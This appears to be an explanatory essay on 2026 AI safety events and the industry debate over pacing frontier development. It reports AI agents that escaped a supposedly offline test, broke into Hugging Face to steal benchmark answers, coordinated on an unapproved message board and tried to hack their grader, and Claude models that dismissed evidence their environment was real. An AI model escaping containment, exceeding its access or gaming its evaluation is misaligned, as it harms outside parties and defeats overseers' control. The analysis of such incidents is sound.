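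### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest public model at the time, and a more powerful unreleased model. It ran both on a public benchmark without the safeguards that normally limit hacking. The models correctly guessed that Hugging Face kept the benchmark's solutions. They got out of an environment that should have had no internet access, broke into Hugging Face's systems and took the solutions, as Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (2026).

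Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, had attacked it. The company had already stopped the attack by the time OpenAI got in touch, and only then learned whose agent it was. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not know about the attack for several days. Hugging Face first tried to defend itself using a model from a leading American developer, but the model's safeguards against hacking interfered, so it used a freely available model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead.

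The attack was much larger than people first thought. METR's investigation found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents trying to find a way past the hacking test had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved.

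Other developers then disclosed similar events. Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they did. CNN reported in August that a model from Meta had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had gained access to three companies.

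### Why this looked different from earlier failures

Most of the failures that changed earlier research became known when outsiders used finished products. Researchers and companies usually responded by testing more before release. In 2026 the tests caused the harm, and one of the models responsible was not on sale. Developers could no longer assume that keeping a dangerous model in the laboratory would prevent harm.

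The models also acted against their makers' wishes. Nobody told the OpenAI agents to attack Hugging Face, whereas Tay's attackers had fed it racist remarks and COMPAS had calculated its scores as designed. OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. It later attributed the break-in, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", meaning strategies at odds with what the designers intended.

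Safety researchers already called this kind of behaviour reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues had illustrated it ten years earlier with an imaginary cleaning robot. Now agents had stolen test answers from a company to get a good result. Yampolskiy, whose field people had once dismissed as science fiction, told Kahn and Forlini that he expected more such incidents. Perrigo called the incident the kind of "warning shot" that safety advocates had long worried about.

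A less alarming explanation is that the companies were careless. OpenAI had removed safeguards and failed to contain its models, and Anthropic had connected a supposed simulation to the internet. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* leaves open whether the hacks came from uncontrollable technology or from negligence across the industry. If carelessness was the whole problem, better test environments would solve it and nobody would need to slow down.

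Carelessness was partly to blame. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) examines how far the company's safeguards covered internal tests, but also discusses misalignment in training and difficult tasks that gave the models no safe way out. OpenAI's admission that its models were misaligned is fairly credible because the company had little to gain from it. A faulty test environment would have been less embarrassing and easier to fix.

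Some companies instead argued for openness. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that defenders everywhere needed broad access to AI. Within days, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open tools for cybersecurity, and many of them signed a letter urging the American government not to ban models with public weights. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not. Perrigo describes models with public weights as three to six months behind the best closed ones. Safety advocates feared that they would soon be capable of the same attack, and that users could remove their safeguards.

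### The employees' petition

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Pacing means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. They were most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors until people can no longer understand or control the result.

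According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), the signatories wanted the option to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They included Amodei and two of his co-founders at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. Staff from nearly a dozen companies signed, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

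The heads of the leading developers had not signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Now some of the most senior people in the industry publicly accepted that they might have to slow down, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the petition. But unlike the 2023 letter, the petition called for no immediate sacrifice. The number of signatures is also hard to interpret, because most people in the industry did not sign (OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees the year before), but some of them may never have seen the petition.

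Sam Altman went a little further in a podcast interview the same day, saying developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden around these new capability levels" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since started another company, wrote beside his signature that developers should begin designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

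On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that controlling AI tightly would mean abandoning Meta's values.

### Coxon's resignation

By early September OpenAI had delayed work on its model Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Pachocki now wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling its models at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

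A few days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said publicly that the industry was gambling with people's lives. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Coxon put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) instead attributes an estimate above 10% to a head of safety at Anthropic.

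The number, whoever gave it, was not wildly out of line with opinion in the field. About half of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys had put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more, though not within so short a time. Coxon stood out because he left a job over the risk, at a company preparing for a huge stock-market listing. His resignation got far more attention than the surveys had. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes that week as the moment when the safety debate reached the general public.

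### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that marked their work. He concluded from it that a more capable group of agents, misaligned to the same degree, could do enormous damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

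He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives independent evaluators much the same access as its own employees. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify that each side complies.

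Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Infobae reports that he promised them desks, passes and company computers, and said Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their reports but could not remove findings just because it disliked them. The American government would have to exempt companies from competition law for them to agree on limits. For the international step, Amodei suggested a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, like the treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles, but he thought it barely possible.

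Amodei had opposed slowing down for years. In an earlier essay he had called substantially slowing AI untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on. In September he still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models could not yet deceive people or carry out attacks, so in his view studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. But models now misbehaved in ways researchers could study, and he thought one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

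This argument is persuasive for laboratory research but less so for the rest of his plan, because passing laws, training evaluators and negotiating with China take years and did not require a misbehaving model. If companies and governments had started this work in 2023, Amodei's second and third steps might have been further along by the time he needed them.

Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators with employee-like access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right". As Berkowitz points out, Musk was selling Anthropic a great deal of data-centre capacity, so he had a commercial interest in staying on good terms with the company.

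The political response was much cooler. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. But by mid-October Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Amodei also welcomed a hotline that the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents.

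### A cancelled model and three dismissals

OpenAI did more than agree with Amodei. It paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in September, according to The Indian Express. It then cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons.

Cancelling a finished product is better evidence of caution than signing a petition, because the company gives up sales of something it has already paid to build. But OpenAI probably lost little, perhaps a few weeks of sales from one version, because customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra by November. It would have lost much more by waiting half a year to respond to a rival's better model.

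In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that safety concerns or speaking out played any part in the decision. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how they had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was their job.

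Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the rules. A company that tests hacking models has good reason to restrict sensitive information, and an employee can break those restrictions while trying to make the company safer. But the dispute was partly about contact with METR, and Altman had promised less than a month earlier to let evaluators in. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, evaluators will have a harder job, because they rely on employees to tell them where to look.

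### What the evaluators have been able to report

Anthropic quickly kept its promise about evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six-member team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic may remove information such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models work. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was talking to Hugging Face.

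A separate METR review, which began before Amodei's essay, shows how much those exceptions could matter. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that this made the work harder to check. He defended the removal with the argument Anthropic had used before, that the details could help other developers move faster.

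Evaluators are in an awkward position because the information the public most needs, why AI research is speeding up, would also do the most to speed up everyone else. For now, readers have to trust METR's judgement. They have somewhat more reason to trust METR than its host company, because METR's conclusions were uncomfortable for the company.

METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish summarised two other findings, that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself and that development could by default get even faster. Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown in the middle of METR's assessment, when his own company was speeding up. This did not break his promise, because Anthropic's only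 unilateral commitment was to the evaluators. Two months after the essay, inspection had improved, but there was no sign yet of slower progress.

Anthropic took one step towards slowing down at the end of November, when it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. If a company works at twice last year's pace but stops for six weeks out of twelve, it makes about as much progress in those twelve weeks as it would have made a year earlier. Postponing one training run slows progress less than a full stop would, because researchers can continue with other work in the meantime.

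### A speed limit that companies could measure

To agree on a limit, companies need something to measure. On 22 November Pachocki proposed pretraining loss in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the loss is *L*, measured with natural logarithms, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−*L*).

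| Stage | Loss on OpenAI's own code | Typical probability of the correct token | What models could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Reason usefully step by step |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| Next range to prepare for | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki proposed that developers commit to not going below an agreed loss until they had reached a specific goal in understanding and monitoring their models. He argued that each step in the table, though it looks small, brought abilities nobody had predicted. He also warned that developers should expect their current ways of checking alignment to get worse as the loss falls.

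Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier rate but five to six months at the new one, which leaves little time to invent better monitoring.

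The cause of the change is less clear. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, though AI has contributed to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) similarly suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast progress is partly catching up and may not last. The measurements are also in doubt, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, because OpenAI used a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

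The figures show how much a company would have to do differently to slow down, but they should not count as proof that OpenAI broke its word. The change began in February, seven months before Altman agreed to pace development, and companies plan training runs long in advance. OpenAI also made a sacrifice by publishing the figures, because competitors can now see how strong its models are.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included the company's own loss figures. He welcomed shared measures but thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One drawback is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A developer could stay above the agreed loss and still make its models more capable in that stage, much as companies have found ways to raise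 their leaderboard rankings. The two chief rivals were exchanging data they had always kept secret, but they had not agreed on a limit.

### Four models in seven weeks

Google did not slow its releases. On 18 November it brought out Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). All four came after Hassabis had supported Amodei's essay. OpenAI and Anthropic also released stronger models that autumn, and Artificial Analysis still ranked both ahead of Google.

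A company can publish several versions of one underlying model, so frequent releases do not necessarily mean fast progress. The releases were also consistent with the pacing the companies had endorsed, since Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training and that progress would still seem fast. Pacing is easy to support because nearly any rate of progress is compatible with it until somebody sets a number.

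Anthropic went public the day after Google's release. It sold about $81 billion of shares and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The company now has more money for safety research, but also many more investors who will lose money if it falls behind. The six-week postponement came after the listing, when shareholders could react to it. One short delay in the first weeks is weak evidence of how the company will act under shareholder pressure. A better test will come when slowing down would mean losing a quarter's growth or its leading position.

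### Those who want more, and those who want something else

Some critics think pacing is far too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence while trying to make them more careful, and that even its own standard of care is badly inadequate. In November Amodei repeated that stopping AI was neither feasible nor desirable, but proposed laws with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. Anyone who thinks researchers do not know how to control a superintelligent system will expect these laws only to delay the same danger slightly. Whether the extra time helps depends on what researchers learn during it, which neither side can know.

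Others ask why companies need the government's help to slow down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, answered the July petition with "They could just stop." David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, likewise replied that the companies were already free to slow down. The law does allow this, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed models without needing permission. But a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, as the race models predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* guesses that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10%, because its staff and computing power would go elsewhere.

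Protesters marched on several companies' headquarters to demand that each chief executive formally promise to pause if everyone else did. Making this promise would be easier for companies than stopping, and it would test whether they mean what they say. It would give rivals no advantage, since it would take effect only when all had agreed. Astral Codex Ten notes that some leaders have hinted at something like it but never followed up. Fear of competition law may partly explain their reluctance, but they could at least state publicly what conditions they would accept.

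Critics also suspect a commercial motive. Strict rules would be easier for Anthropic and OpenAI to meet than for a small competitor, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open models and concentrate power in his own company. The suspicion is reasonable, but Coxon and more than 1,000 employees had raised fears like those in the essay before it was published, and most of them don't set their companies' strategy.

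The hardest objection to answer concerns China. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down, and the petition's signatories accepted that no company or country would slow down alone. Amodei thinks American companies could slow down together without losing their lead, provided that the United States also limits China's access to advanced chips. If the lead is about six months, it could allow a delay of perhaps that length, but not the one or two years he hopes for. The chip limits might lengthen the lead, but they also give the Chinese government a reason to see a slowdown as a way of holding China back, and so to refuse the agreement that a longer one would need.

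In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will be transformative and keep improving quickly, but expect its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. They call instead for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. Hugging Face's response to the attack on it is a good example of such resilience. The company contained hundreds of agents without help from the developer whose models were attacking it, and might have done so more easily if the first model it tried had not refused to help. Resilience does not depend on a treaty with China or on trust between competitors, but it takes time to build, which was the reason Altman gave in July for pacing.
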